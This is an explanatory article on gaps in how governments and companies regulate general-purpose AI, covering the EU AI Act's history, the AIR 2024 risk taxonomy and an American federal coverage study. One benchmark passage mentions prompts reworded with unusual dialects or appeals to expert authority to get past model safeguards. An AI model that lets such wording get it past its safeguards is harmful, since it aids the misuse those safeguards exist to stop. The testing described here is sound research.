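# Gaps in government regulation of general-purpose AI models

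## How governments and companies make rules for general-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI model, also called a foundation model, is trained on broad data, can do many tasks, and can be built into many products. Two well-known examples, both from the American company OpenAI, are GPT-4, which writes text, and DALL-E, which draws pictures. Governments in Europe, the United States and Asia have begun to write rules for such models or for the products that contain them, and the companies that develop the models have written their own. These rules cover only some risks, and a risk that no government rule covers is a regulatory gap. A gap can arise because a law does not name the risk, leaves out the model or its developer, takes effect too late, or imposes no binding duty. It can also arise because nobody checks whether the law is followed.

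### Products and the models inside them

A general-purpose AI model is hard to regulate because it can be used in thousands of products. The Future of Life Institute (2022), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, gave early examples of language models that developers had adapted into Clinical BERT for medical text, FinEAS for financial text and Codex for computer code. Each adaptation inherits abilities and faults from the underlying model, but none reveals all of them. A hospital that buys a tool for summarising patient notes will test whether the summaries are accurate, but it has no reason to find out whether the same model can help someone break into a computer network. The firm that sold the tool may not know either.

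The explanatory preamble to the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes AI models from AI systems (*Recital 97*). A model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses a GPT model to produce its answers.

Companies are also classified by role, mostly using terms from the EU AI Act's *Article 3*. A provider develops a model, or has it developed, and makes it available under its own name, free or for a fee. A downstream provider builds a model into its own system. A downstream modifier alters another company's model, for instance by further training, and offers the result. If the original is an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, its provider may not know who these other companies are.

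A legislature can regulate AI products or the models they are built on. Use-based regulation ties duties to a product's purpose, so software for screening job applicants carries strict duties and a spam filter carries none. Model-based regulation ties duties to the model and its provider, regardless of how customers use it. A legal commentary on Mondaq compares a high-risk product to a supersonic aircraft and a highly capable model to a powerful jet engine, which engineers can fit into civilian or military machines and which may be dangerous before anyone knows what it will power.

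Regulating uses of AI has considerable advantages. An employer that screens applicants with software can see whom it rejects and check for discrimination, which the model's provider usually cannot do, and harmless products are spared the paperwork. But the work then falls on companies that often cannot inspect the model they bought. Use-based rules also deal poorly with harms outside any legitimate product's purpose, such as cyberattacks planned with a chatbot. Rules on models place the duty on the company that can test and change the model, but they require regulators to judge danger in advance and somewhat in the abstract. Regulators also have to decide which models to cover, for instance with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a law applies.

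### How the EU AI Act acquired rules for models

The EU first set out to regulate particular uses of AI. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) presented the law as a response to the risks of "certain uses" of the technology. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an early legal analysis, points out that many of the proposal's mechanisms came from EU product safety law. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider would have to put it through a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that it meets the legal requirements.

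This works only if someone can say what the product is for. The legal term is "intended purpose", which means the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A lift and a program that ranks CVs both have an intended purpose. But the provider of a model that translates, answers questions and writes code can truthfully leave its purpose open, and a list of high-risk purposes then doesn't cover the model.

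Within months, outside observers noticed that the draft AI Act did not address general-purpose AI. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that his own organisation, the Future of Life Institute, and others warned about this in a public consultation in August 2021. The institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) is dated 4 August. The Mozilla Foundation, in *How the EU Can Take On General Purpose AI*, called the omission "a major loophole". The Future of Life Institute also cites ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI. ALLAI reversed the usual economic objection, arguing that leaving general-purpose systems out of the Act could stifle innovation because of where the burden would then fall.

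The Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states negotiate, at first moved the other way. On 29 November 2021 its Slovenian presidency circulated a compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2021). Uuk treats it as the earliest hint that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment, but that is a generous reading, because the new Article 52a was an exemption. The drafters reasoned that general-purpose systems had no intended purpose, so putting one on the market, open source or not, would not by itself trigger any of the Act's requirements. Anyone who built such a system into a regulated product would count as the provider of that product and carry the duties. The company that supplied the system was only to "cooperate, as appropriate", and even that appeared only in a recital. Under this text the small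 firm selling note-summarising software to hospitals would have been responsible for a model that a far larger company had built.

France took over the presidency in 2022 and pressed for separate rules. Its proposed definition, quoted in *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), still depended on whether the provider intended a system to perform "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition or translation. On 6 December 2022, about a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council adopted its common position. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement* records that it contained a new Title IA for systems that can serve many purposes. The governments now accepted that providers of such systems should have some duties.

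The European Parliament went further and proposed regulating the model itself. Its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) amendments, adopted on 14 June 2023, define a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The model's provider would have duties based on how the model was made and what it can do, rather than on the purpose the provider declares. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* describes this as perhaps the most significant departure from the drafts of the Commission and the Council.

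The final negotiations put the rules for models in doubt again. France, which had changed its position, joined Germany and Italy in pressing to replace them with codes of conduct, Agence Europe reported. Negotiators settled the question in the first 22 hours of a session that began on 6 December 2023, and the agency judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming* describes the compromise as tiered, with some obligations for all foundation models and stricter ones for "high-impact" models. Negotiators agreed on the whole Act on 9 December. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes the outcome as a governance track parallel to the older classification of systems by risk.

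The adopted EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

Uuk argues that ChatGPT made a known problem politically impossible to ignore, but does not credit it with the change. The dates support his claim that the problem was already known, but they support his account of steady adaptation less well. In November 2021, the Council presidency knew about general-purpose AI and proposed to leave it out of the EU's AI Act. Duties for general-purpose AI systems were under discussion before ChatGPT appeared, but Parliament adopted duties for models only after the public had been using ChatGPT for half a year. *General-purpose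 AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the final Act as a shift from reactive to proactive governance, but leaves open whether anyone can enforce it.

### Law, guidance, codes and company policies

The AI Act is binding law, and the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking it. Authorities also publish guidance to explain how they interpret a law, without adding duties to it. For example, in its questions and answers on general-purpose models, the Commission describes systemic risk more plainly than the Act does, as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time.

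Companies choose whether to sign a voluntary code, such as the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025. Nearly a thousand stakeholders helped to draft it, according to Uuk, and a provider can use the code to show that it meets the Act's duties for general-purpose models. More than twenty companies have signed. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still comply with the Act, and must show in some other way that they meet the duties covered by the parts they did not sign.

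Companies also write rules of their own. An acceptable use policy is the part of a contract or licence that forbids customers from using a developer's model in certain ways, such as to write malicious software. A frontier safety framework states which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what the developer commits to do when a model has them. The developer can revise these commitments unless a law prevents it.

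In the United States, the federal government has so far mostly produced documents that place no duties on developers. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" to Congress, and in July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, sought comment on a draft policy statement arguing that federal rules can override state laws. None of the three is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). A bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Its Democratic sponsor was still reworking it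 in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Meanwhile, the states have gone ahead with AI regulation without comprehensive federal legislation (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

China combines binding rules for particular sectors with detailed technical standards. IBTimes UK's *3 Years After ChatGPT, the World Still Can't Agree on AI Rules* (2026) reports that in January 2026 an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law brought AI into Chinese national law for the first time.

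Among the instruments in force or adopted by December 2026 are the following:

| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Date | Binding? | Models or uses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act | Adopted 2024; duties for models since August 2025 | Yes | Both |
| EU | Code of Practice | July 2025 | No | Models |
| US (federal) | Executive Order 14365 | December 2025 | On federal agencies | Neither; directed at state AI laws |
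| US (federal) | White House legislative framework | March 2026 | No | Neither yet; a proposal to Congress |
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | Signed September 2025; in force January 2026 | Yes | Models |
| New York | RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; in force January 2027 | Yes | Models |
| China | Interim Measures for generative AI services | In force August 2023 | Yes | Services offered to the public |
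| China | Cybersecurity Law amendment | In force January 2026 | Yes | AI in general |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | In force January 2026 | Yes | Both |
| UK | White paper on AI regulation | March 2023 | No | Uses, through existing regulators |

### What a rule needs in order to reach a risk

A rule listed as "binding" in a table may still not protect anyone from a given harm. Toys are a fair comparison, because the Commission drew its first draft of the AI Act from the same product safety tradition as European toy rules. Suppose a small child could choke on a teddy bear's glass eye.

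A rule protects a child from choking on a teddy bear's eye only if it meets five conditions. If any one of them fails, the child depends on the maker's goodwill. First, the rule must name the risk. Toy safety law expressly covers small parts, but a law that covered only fire would allow a bear with loose eyes. Second, the rule must cover the bear. In the EU, an almost identical bear that the maker labels for collectors aged fourteen and over is not legally a toy, though a toddler may well get hold of it. Third, the rule must apply at the right stage. Toy safety rules start to apply when the maker puts the bear on the market, so they do not cover a prototype that the designer takes home to her children. Fourth, the rule must legally require the maker to fasten the eye securely, because a recommendation would leave the choice to the maker. Fifth, someone must check that the maker complies,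 perhaps an inspector who buys bears from shops and pulls at their eyes.

Risks are harder to name for general-purpose AI than for toys. The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on "the society as a whole", a phrase so broad that it specifies very little. Coverage means whether, and how specifically, a document addresses a given risk. It is worth measuring, but coverage alone does not show how well anyone controls the risk.

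The Slovenian text of 2021 was too narrow in scope. Even if the Act had listed every danger of medical software, it would not have covered the general-purpose model inside that software.

The stage at which rules take effect matters most for internal deployment, when a company uses a model it developed without releasing it to customers. Under the EU AI Act's recital on general-purpose models, the duties should begin once a provider places its model on the market and should not apply to certain purely internal uses. Under the same recital, however, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. This leaves it unclear whether the duties apply to a powerful model that its developer is running in-house but has not released.

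A rule can have everything it needs except a binding duty to follow it. For example, a company's safety framework may describe a dangerous capability far more precisely than any law does, but the company may still be free to change that description a month later.

Providers have had to comply with the EU's rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not supervise or enforce compliance until 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to request information, evaluate models and demand that a provider withdraw a model from the market. The office had more than 125 employees in July 2026, according to Uuk. Providers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

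## Comparing the risks that governments and companies name

One way to look for regulatory gaps is to list every risk that existing rules mention and check which governments and companies leave each one out. In *AI Risk Categorization Decoded*, Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024) did this for the European Union, the United States, mainland China and nine AI developers. In the documents they read, the companies' policies together named more risks than the governments' rules did. This is weaker evidence of regulatory gaps than it seems, because the researchers chose companies with detailed policies and because a company's rules for its customers serve a different purpose from a law.

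### How the researchers built their list

The comparison covers eight government documents. Two are EU laws, the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed personal data since 2018. One is American, the executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. The other five are Chinese and cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and other synthetic media, ethics review in science and technology, and generative AI services, which have both a regulation (the Interim Measures) and a technical standard (the Basic Security Requirements).

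The comparison covers 16 company documents, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Cohere, Mistral, Stability AI, DeepSeek and Baidu. Nearly all are acceptable use policies, or terms of service with similar prohibitions. The researchers grouped them into 13 sets. Cohere's three documents make up one set, while OpenAI has two sets because it rewrote its policy in January 2024. Meta, Google and DeepSeek also have two each, one for their online services and one for the licences on their open-weight models.

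The researchers left out Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and 01.AI because they found these companies' policies too general to add anything to the list. They also excluded frontier safety frameworks because they considered a company's ban on certain uses easier to compare with a legal prohibition.

The researchers then read every line of every document, noted each risk, and reworded the entries so that the same risk always had the same name. They did this by hand because a language model might have invented risks. OpenAI, for example, forbade tailored legal, medical or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it. Google's policy for its Gemma models forbade the unlicensed practice of law, medicine, accounting or finance, and misleading claims of expertise in fields such as government services. The researchers recorded legal, medical and financial advice as risks that both companies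 named. They listed accounting and government services separately because no other developer had mentioned them.

The result is AIR 2024, a risk taxonomy with four levels. The entries on accounting and law, for example, belong to a level-3 category called "advice in heavily regulated industries". That category is part of "operational misuses" on level 2, which is part of "system and operational risks" on level 1.

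| Level 1 | Level-2 categories | Level-3 categories | Level-4 categories | Example from level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 2 | 6 | 38 | Malware |
| Content safety risks | 5 | 17 | 79 | Bullying |
| Societal risks | 5 | 14 | 52 | Discouraging people from voting |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 4 | 8 | 145 | Privacy violations involving health data |
| Total | 16 | 45 | 314 | |

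The total of 314 overstates how many different dangers the researchers found, because 132 of the categories (42%) were made by combining items from two lists. The complete list appears in *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a set of test questions that the same nine researchers built with several others. It combines eight kinds of privacy violation with nine types of data to make 72 categories, and three kinds of discrimination with twenty protected characteristics to make 60. Listing all these items separately would have produced 40 entries instead of 132, and 222 in all. The combinations do help people who test models, because a model may protect health data but still reveal a person's location.

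The multiplication hardly affects the comparison between governments and companies, which uses the 45 categories on level 3. But "unauthorized privacy violations" and "types of sensitive data" are separate categories on that level, so a document can score twice for one thorough rule on privacy.

The paper doesn't describe any check in which two people independently coded the same document, and some of the coding is debatable. For example, the AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation, and the researchers filed this ban under hate and toxicity, as "perpetuating harmful beliefs". But a gambling app that targets people with dementia exploits a vulnerability without spreading any belief. Another reader might well have filed the ban under manipulation, which would have slightly changed the EU's total.

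### What governments name

EU law names 23 of the 45 level-3 risk categories. The researchers included risks that appear only in the opening recitals of the AI Act and the GDPR. Recitals explain a law's aims but impose no duties. The researchers found that the AI Act sets mandatory requirements for only 7 of the 23 categories.

These two numbers differ in scope. The 23 covers both the AI Act and the GDPR, while the 7 covers only the AI Act and so excludes the GDPR's binding duties on personal data. The caption also describes the 7 as the Act's "high-risk and unacceptable" categories, so the count seems to leave out the Act's separate duty to assess and reduce systemic risk.

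The number 7 is in doubt because *AIR-Bench 2024* counts 11 high-risk and unacceptable categories, as does its 2025 conference version. On either count, the AI Act applies its strictest requirements to fewer than half of the categories that EU law names.

The American figure is also uncertain, because the paper lists 20 risk categories for the executive order in a caption but 16 in the text. *AIR-Bench 2024* uses 20.

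The order's most distinctive category was harm to workers. It stated that AI should not be deployed in ways that worsen job quality, encourage undue surveillance of workers or cause harmful disruption to the labour force. Zeng, Klyman and colleagues call these harms "prohibited", which is too strong, because the order mainly directed federal agencies to take some 150 actions. Most developers would have had new duties only if an agency then wrote binding rules. The researchers expected companies that trained a model with at least 10^26 operations to face requirements such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They also write that no other regulation covers harm to workers, but *AIR-Bench 2024* lists the EU AI Act as prohibiting it too.

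China's five documents list 23 categories, as many as the EU's laws, and describe them in more detail. The Interim Measures alone list 20. The Basic Security Requirements list 31 specific risks, such as the promotion of ethnic hatred and gender discrimination, which companies must keep out of the content their models generate. Of the three jurisdictions, only China names disruption of the social order or damage to a person's "dignity, honor and reputation".

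The researchers also looked for categories that all three jurisdictions name. They give the total as seven but list ten, including automated decision-making, misrepresentation and privacy violations. *AIR-Bench 2024* gives a different list of seven. Diplomats looking for common ground can use the overlap, but the count of shared categories is unreliable.

### What companies name

By the researchers' count, DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each covered more than 70% of the 45 categories. A policy earned half a point for a risk it mentioned without elaborating. DeepSeek covered the most and was the only one of the nine companies to offer its services in the EU, the United States and China.

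All 13 sets of company documents cover privacy violations, sensitive data, criminal activity and harassment. All but one cover sexual content for money, the celebration of suffering, and child sexual abuse material. Baidu's user agreement leaves out child sexual abuse material.

Other risks appear in very few policies. Only DeepSeek and Baidu name offensive language, disruption of the social order, unfair market practices and what the taxonomy calls fraudulent schemes. Only Stability AI, a leading maker of image generators, specifically names non-consensual nudity, and only OpenAI's 2024 policy names attempts to deter people from taking part in democracy. Six of the 13 sets explicitly discuss AI systems that operate unsafely without a human in control.

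None of the companies names harm to workers as a risk. A usage policy may be an unlikely place to list it, since some customers will want to use the product to monitor their staff.

Policies can mention the same category of risk but leave out many of the specific risks within it. The taxonomy divides harassment, for example, into 11 specific risks: bullying, threats, intimidation, shaming, humiliation, insults or personal attacks, abuse, provoking, trolling, doxxing and cursing. Every set of policies mentions harassment, but the most detailed ones, from Cohere and DeepSeek, name only 6 of the 11.

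Whether the missing five matter depends on which they are. Doxxing means publishing someone's private details to expose them. If a man asks a chatbot to find his former girlfriend's current address and post it online, a policy that names doxxing plainly forbids it, while it is unclear whether a policy that names only bullying and insults does. But a policy that forbids abuse and personal attacks probably covers cursing too. A low count on level 4 can mean that the policy has a real omission or just that the company used fewer synonyms.

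The researchers compared DeepSeek's and Baidu's policies with the Interim Measures to see how closely companies follow a law that binds them. Both companies cover more than 90% of the 20 categories in the measures. The two exceptions the researchers name are autonomous unsafe operation and advice in heavily regulated industries. Missing two of 20 categories would give exactly 90%, so the higher figure may reflect partial credit. The measures treat the use of generative AI in medical information services, psychological counselling and automated control systems as a key risk. The two companies' policies do not explicitly mention these uses, but their disclaimers state that users "bear all risks" of the service.

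The close match suggests that binding law influences what companies write, but does not prove it, because the researchers did not compare the policies with versions from before the measures took effect in August 2023.

### Whether companies really name more risks

Zeng, Klyman and colleagues conclude that government regulation of AI "may not be as expansive as is commonly claimed". Their main evidence is that the companies' combined list of risks is longer than the governments'. It covers 44 of the 45 level-3 categories, all except harm to workers. But each added document can lengthen a combined list, and there were twice as many company documents as government documents. The companies' list also combines the policies of nine companies, and no customer has to obey all of them at once.

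It is fairer to compare individual company policies with individual jurisdictions. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic in this table come from *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the benchmark. The figure for DeepSeek's licence is the sum of the categories it covers in detail.

| Rules | Level-3 categories, out of 45 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act and GDPR, with recitals | 23 | 51% |
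| EU: AI Act, high-risk and unacceptable categories only | 7 or 11 | 16% or 24% |
| US: executive order of October 2023 | 16 or 20 | 36% or 44% |
| China: all five documents | 23 | 51% |
| China: Interim Measures alone | 20 | 44% |
| OpenAI: usage policies of January 2024 | 32 | 71% |
| Anthropic: acceptable use policy | 31 | 69% |
| DeepSeek: licence for its open-weight model | 10 or 11 | 22% or 24% |

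OpenAI and Anthropic each name clearly more risk categories than any of the three jurisdictions, although Anthropic's 31 categories come to slightly less than the 70% that the original study reported. DeepSeek's licence covers less than half as many as EU law. This matters because DeepSeek's longer policy applies to its online service, which people who download the model and run it on their own computers may never use.

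Other companies' policies also leave out many risks. Google's policies cover only two or three of the societal risks. Mistral's prohibit none of them specifically and rely on a general ban on illegal content. The gap between companies and governments would have looked smaller still if the researchers had included Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and 01.AI, whose policies they excluded as too vague.

The list may also favour the companies. The researchers created a category whenever a document named a new risk, so a danger that only one company mentions counts as missing from every government's rules. A danger that nobody mentions is not on the list, so the study cannot reveal gaps that governments and companies share.

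Baidu's user agreement omits child sexual abuse material, but distributing it is a crime in China, Europe and the United States. Apart from the GDPR, though, the study includes almost no general law. It leaves out criminal codes, consumer protection law, and the American statutes on privacy and civil rights. Yet it gives companies credit for repeating what such laws already forbid. For example, all 13 sets of company policies score for "other unlawful/criminal activities". If the researchers had added the criminal code of a single EU country, the EU's total of 23 would probably have risen considerably.

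General law, however, applies mostly to the person who commits the fraud or sends the threats, and usually after the damage is done. It seldom requires a model's developer to check beforehand whether the model would help someone do these things. Many of the categories missing from AI regulation are therefore gaps in developers' obligations, even when the harmful act is already illegal.

Usage policies don't fill those gaps either, because they too are aimed at users. When Anthropic's policy forbids malware, its customers agree not to use the model to write it, but Anthropic doesn't promise that the model will refuse. A law that names malware can require the developer to prevent it. Counting malware as one category in each hides this difference in who is responsible.

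The comparison shows that developers can describe these risks in writing, so a legislature that wants to name them can borrow their wording. Zeng, Klyman and colleagues also suggest that new requirements might place no extra burden on some companies, but that depends on how closely the companies follow their own policies.

A longer list of risks is not always better. DeepSeek and Baidu forbid content that subverts state power or damages state interests, as Chinese regulators require, and the researchers acknowledge that some of these bans amount to censorship. EU law has no such ban and should not add one. Removing these entries would make little difference to the totals, because they fall largely under one level-3 category, disruption of the social order, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies do not cover.

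Including the frontier safety frameworks could only have improved the companies' showing, since they cover dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks and might have added categories to the companies' side. The frameworks would also have matched legislation more closely, because they contain a developer's commitments about its own conduct. Without them, the study offers little on the dangerous capabilities that newer laws on frontier models address.

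Governments also name some risks that most companies leave out. Unfair market practices are among the ten categories that the paper lists as common to the EU, the United States and China, but only two of the nine companies mention them. No company policy mentions harm to workers. The AI company itself could cause either harm, and companies write usage policies to restrict users rather than themselves.

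The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one it states. In mid-2024, the developers with the most detailed policies named more risks in their rules for customers than the EU, the United States or China named in their rules on AI.

### What has changed since 2024

The American part of the comparison is out of date. The study's only American document was the executive order, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. Its 16 or 20 categories, including harm to workers, therefore no longer describe federal policy. A new count would have to start from state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which didn't exist at the time of the study.

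The EU figures also need to be recounted. The study appeared before the AI Act entered into force and before the Code of Practice was drafted. The code's chapter on safety and security spells out risks that the Act describes only in broad terms, including cyberattacks and the loss of human control over a model. Because the code is voluntary, it is a matter of judgement whether these risks should now be added to the 7 or 11 categories with mandatory requirements.

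Company policies change even faster. When OpenAI rewrote its policies in January 2024, it dropped its specific bans on depicting violence and on military uses, shortened some language on fraud, and added detail on political manipulation and interference with democracy. The researchers planned to update their taxonomy as policies changed.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of more than a thousand AI risks, added the taxonomy and 12 other documents in December 2024 (*Repository Updates*, 2024). The repository's staff record risks as each source presents them and then sort them into their own scheme. They did not check the study's coding against the laws and company policies, so the taxonomy's inclusion does not confirm the study's numbers.

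### Testing models against the list

Zeng, Yang and colleagues mainly used the taxonomy to test models. They first checked which of its 45 categories three earlier safety benchmarks had covered. HarmBench covered 12, HEx-PHI 23 and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight older benchmarks, 32. All three missed six categories, including automated decision-making (deciding who gets a loan, for example), which EU, American and Chinese rules all name.

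To fill such gaps, the researchers produced 5,694 prompts covering all 314 categories. Language models drafted the prompts and people edited them. The researchers then added versions that used unusual dialects or appealed to expert authority, since such wording can get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an unclear response and 0 for help with the request. Its grades agreed closely with human graders', with a kappa score of 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

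Refusal rates varied widely among the 22 models in the test. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet refused 89% of the requests, while DBRX Instruct, from the American company Databricks, refused 15%. Even the Claude 3 models refused fewer than 20% of requests for advice in heavily regulated industries, a category that Anthropic's policy covers.

Zeng, Yang and colleagues also report that the Claude 3 models refused only about 71% of requests in the AI Act's 11 high-risk and unacceptable categories, and that no model fully matched the Act's risk guidelines. But a refusal rate is a poor measure of compliance with the Act. In one prompt, a model acting as a bank's assistant has to decide whether a man with a credit score of 720 and an income of $75,000 should get a $50,000 loan. The Act treats assessing creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so a bank may use AI for it if the system meets requirements such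 as documentation and human oversight. Whether the model answers or refuses doesn't show whether the system meets those requirements.

The researchers acknowledge part of this, noting that refusing everything may not be ideal and that they tested the model alone, although in practice a person may check its answers.

The benchmark has also become less useful for telling models apart. Stanford AIMS's *AIR-Bench 2024*, an online record of the results, now includes 66 models and marks the benchmark as saturated. Developers also rarely publish results of this kind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that almost all leading developers report their models' scores on capability tests, but their reporting on responsible AI tests remains sparse.

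## Risks that the rules barely treat

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) scored 684 American federal documents on whether they mention a risk in passing or set out what people must do about it. Nearly half mention the security of AI systems, but only nine mention the dangers that arise when AI agents interact. Of the 21 that mention AI concentrating power in a few hands, one sets out detailed measures against it.

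### How the federal study counts

The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They include enacted laws, bills, executive orders and agency guidance whose last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The researchers used the 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository's scheme.

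A language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored every document for every risk. A document got 1 if it did not mention the risk, 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3 if it described measures with clear procedures, which usually takes at least a paragraph.

Hung and colleagues turn these scores into two measures. Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention a risk. Depth is the share of those documents that score a 3. System security, for example, appears in 332 documents, so its breadth is 332/684, or 49%. Of those, 73 treat it in detail, so its depth is 73/332, or 22%. The risks of interacting agents appear in 9 documents, one of which goes into detail, for a breadth of 1.3% and a depth of 11%.

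| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of AI systems | 332 | 73 | 49% | 22% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 | 23% | 39% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 | 16% | 43% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 | 12% | 29% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 6% | 5% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 | 5% | 19% |
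| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 | 3% | 5% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 | 2% | 0% |
| Interacting agents | 9 | 1 | 1% | 11% |
| Welfare of AI systems | 0 | 0 | 0% | none |

"Devaluation of human effort" means that people lose income from art, writing or code, and others value their skills less, because AI can copy such work cheaply.

Depth is an unreliable measure for risks that few documents mention. If the model had given a 3 to one more of the nine documents on interacting agents, the depth for that risk would have doubled to 22%, the same as for system security. Breadth is a safer guide for these risks. But depth is often low even for widely mentioned risks, and no risk has detailed measures in more than half of its mentions.

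### What experts expect from the same risks

How much thin coverage matters depends on how large the risks are. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts about the same 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may change their ratings. The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

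The experts put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies took no further measures. When they assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and concentration of power (11%).

American federal documents cover these five risks very unevenly. Dangerous capabilities appear in 123 documents and weapons and cyberattacks in 112. Environmental harm appears in only 38, inequality and worse jobs in 36, and concentration of power in 21. So three of the five risks that experts expect to remain serious even after sensible precautions are among those federal documents mention least.

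The survey's percentages call for caution because, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, and a loss of $100 billion is far easier to imagine than a million deaths. Forecasters in tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths gave estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The survey is more useful for ranking risks than for predicting disasters, and even the ranking is imprecise. For example, the mean estimate for concentration of power without further measures was 18%, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 25%.

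### Comparing attention with vulnerability

The experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy are to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Hung and colleagues compare these ratings with the sectors that federal documents mention. For each pair of a risk and a sector, they calculate:

attention divergence = (vulnerability − 1) / 4 − sector share

The first term converts the rating to a scale from 0 to 1. The sector share is the proportion of documents on the risk that also mention the sector. A positive result means the sector gets less attention than its vulnerability would suggest.

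For example, experts rated finance and insurance as extremely vulnerable to fraud, so the first term is (5 − 1)/4 = 1. Of the 160 documents that mention fraud, about 32 (20%) also mention finance, so the attention divergence is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

That number is less alarming than it looks, because it would fall to zero only if every document on fraud also mentioned finance. A law against using cloned voices to trick people out of their savings protects a bank's customers even if it never mentions banks. Hung and colleagues accept this and use the scores to rank sectors.

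A further score takes depth into account:

integrated governance divergence = (vulnerability − 1) / 4 − √(sector share × adjusted depth)

Adjusted depth is 0.1 + 0.9 × depth, so that a brief mention still counts. Suppose that 40% of the documents mentioning both fraud and finance contained detailed measures. Adjusted depth would be 0.46, the square root of 0.2 × 0.46 would be about 0.3, and the divergence would fall from 0.8 to 0.7. The score would improve even though most of these documents lack detailed measures, because the square root raises the coverage figure whenever adjusted depth is higher than the sector share. A second score lower than the first therefore doesn't mean that the rules are thorough.

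The researchers combine each sector's 24 divergences into one integrated score by squaring them, averaging them and taking the square root, which gives large gaps extra weight. Finance and health care score worst. Experts gave finance the top vulnerability rating for 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 93 of the 684 documents mention finance. Public administration, which experts considered less vulnerable to most risks, appears in 392.

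Banks and hospitals, however, have long had their own rules, and most of those rules don't mention AI, so AGORA leaves them out. The low score for finance means that federal AI documents contain little about it. Finding out whether bank customers lack protection would require reading banking law.

### How far to trust the counts

Nobody checked most of the scores by hand. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes the pilot for the mapping, in which researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used the best model to classify more than 950. In a related project, reported in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) had people do the final coding because language models sometimes invented, merged or missed items when extracting them from documents.

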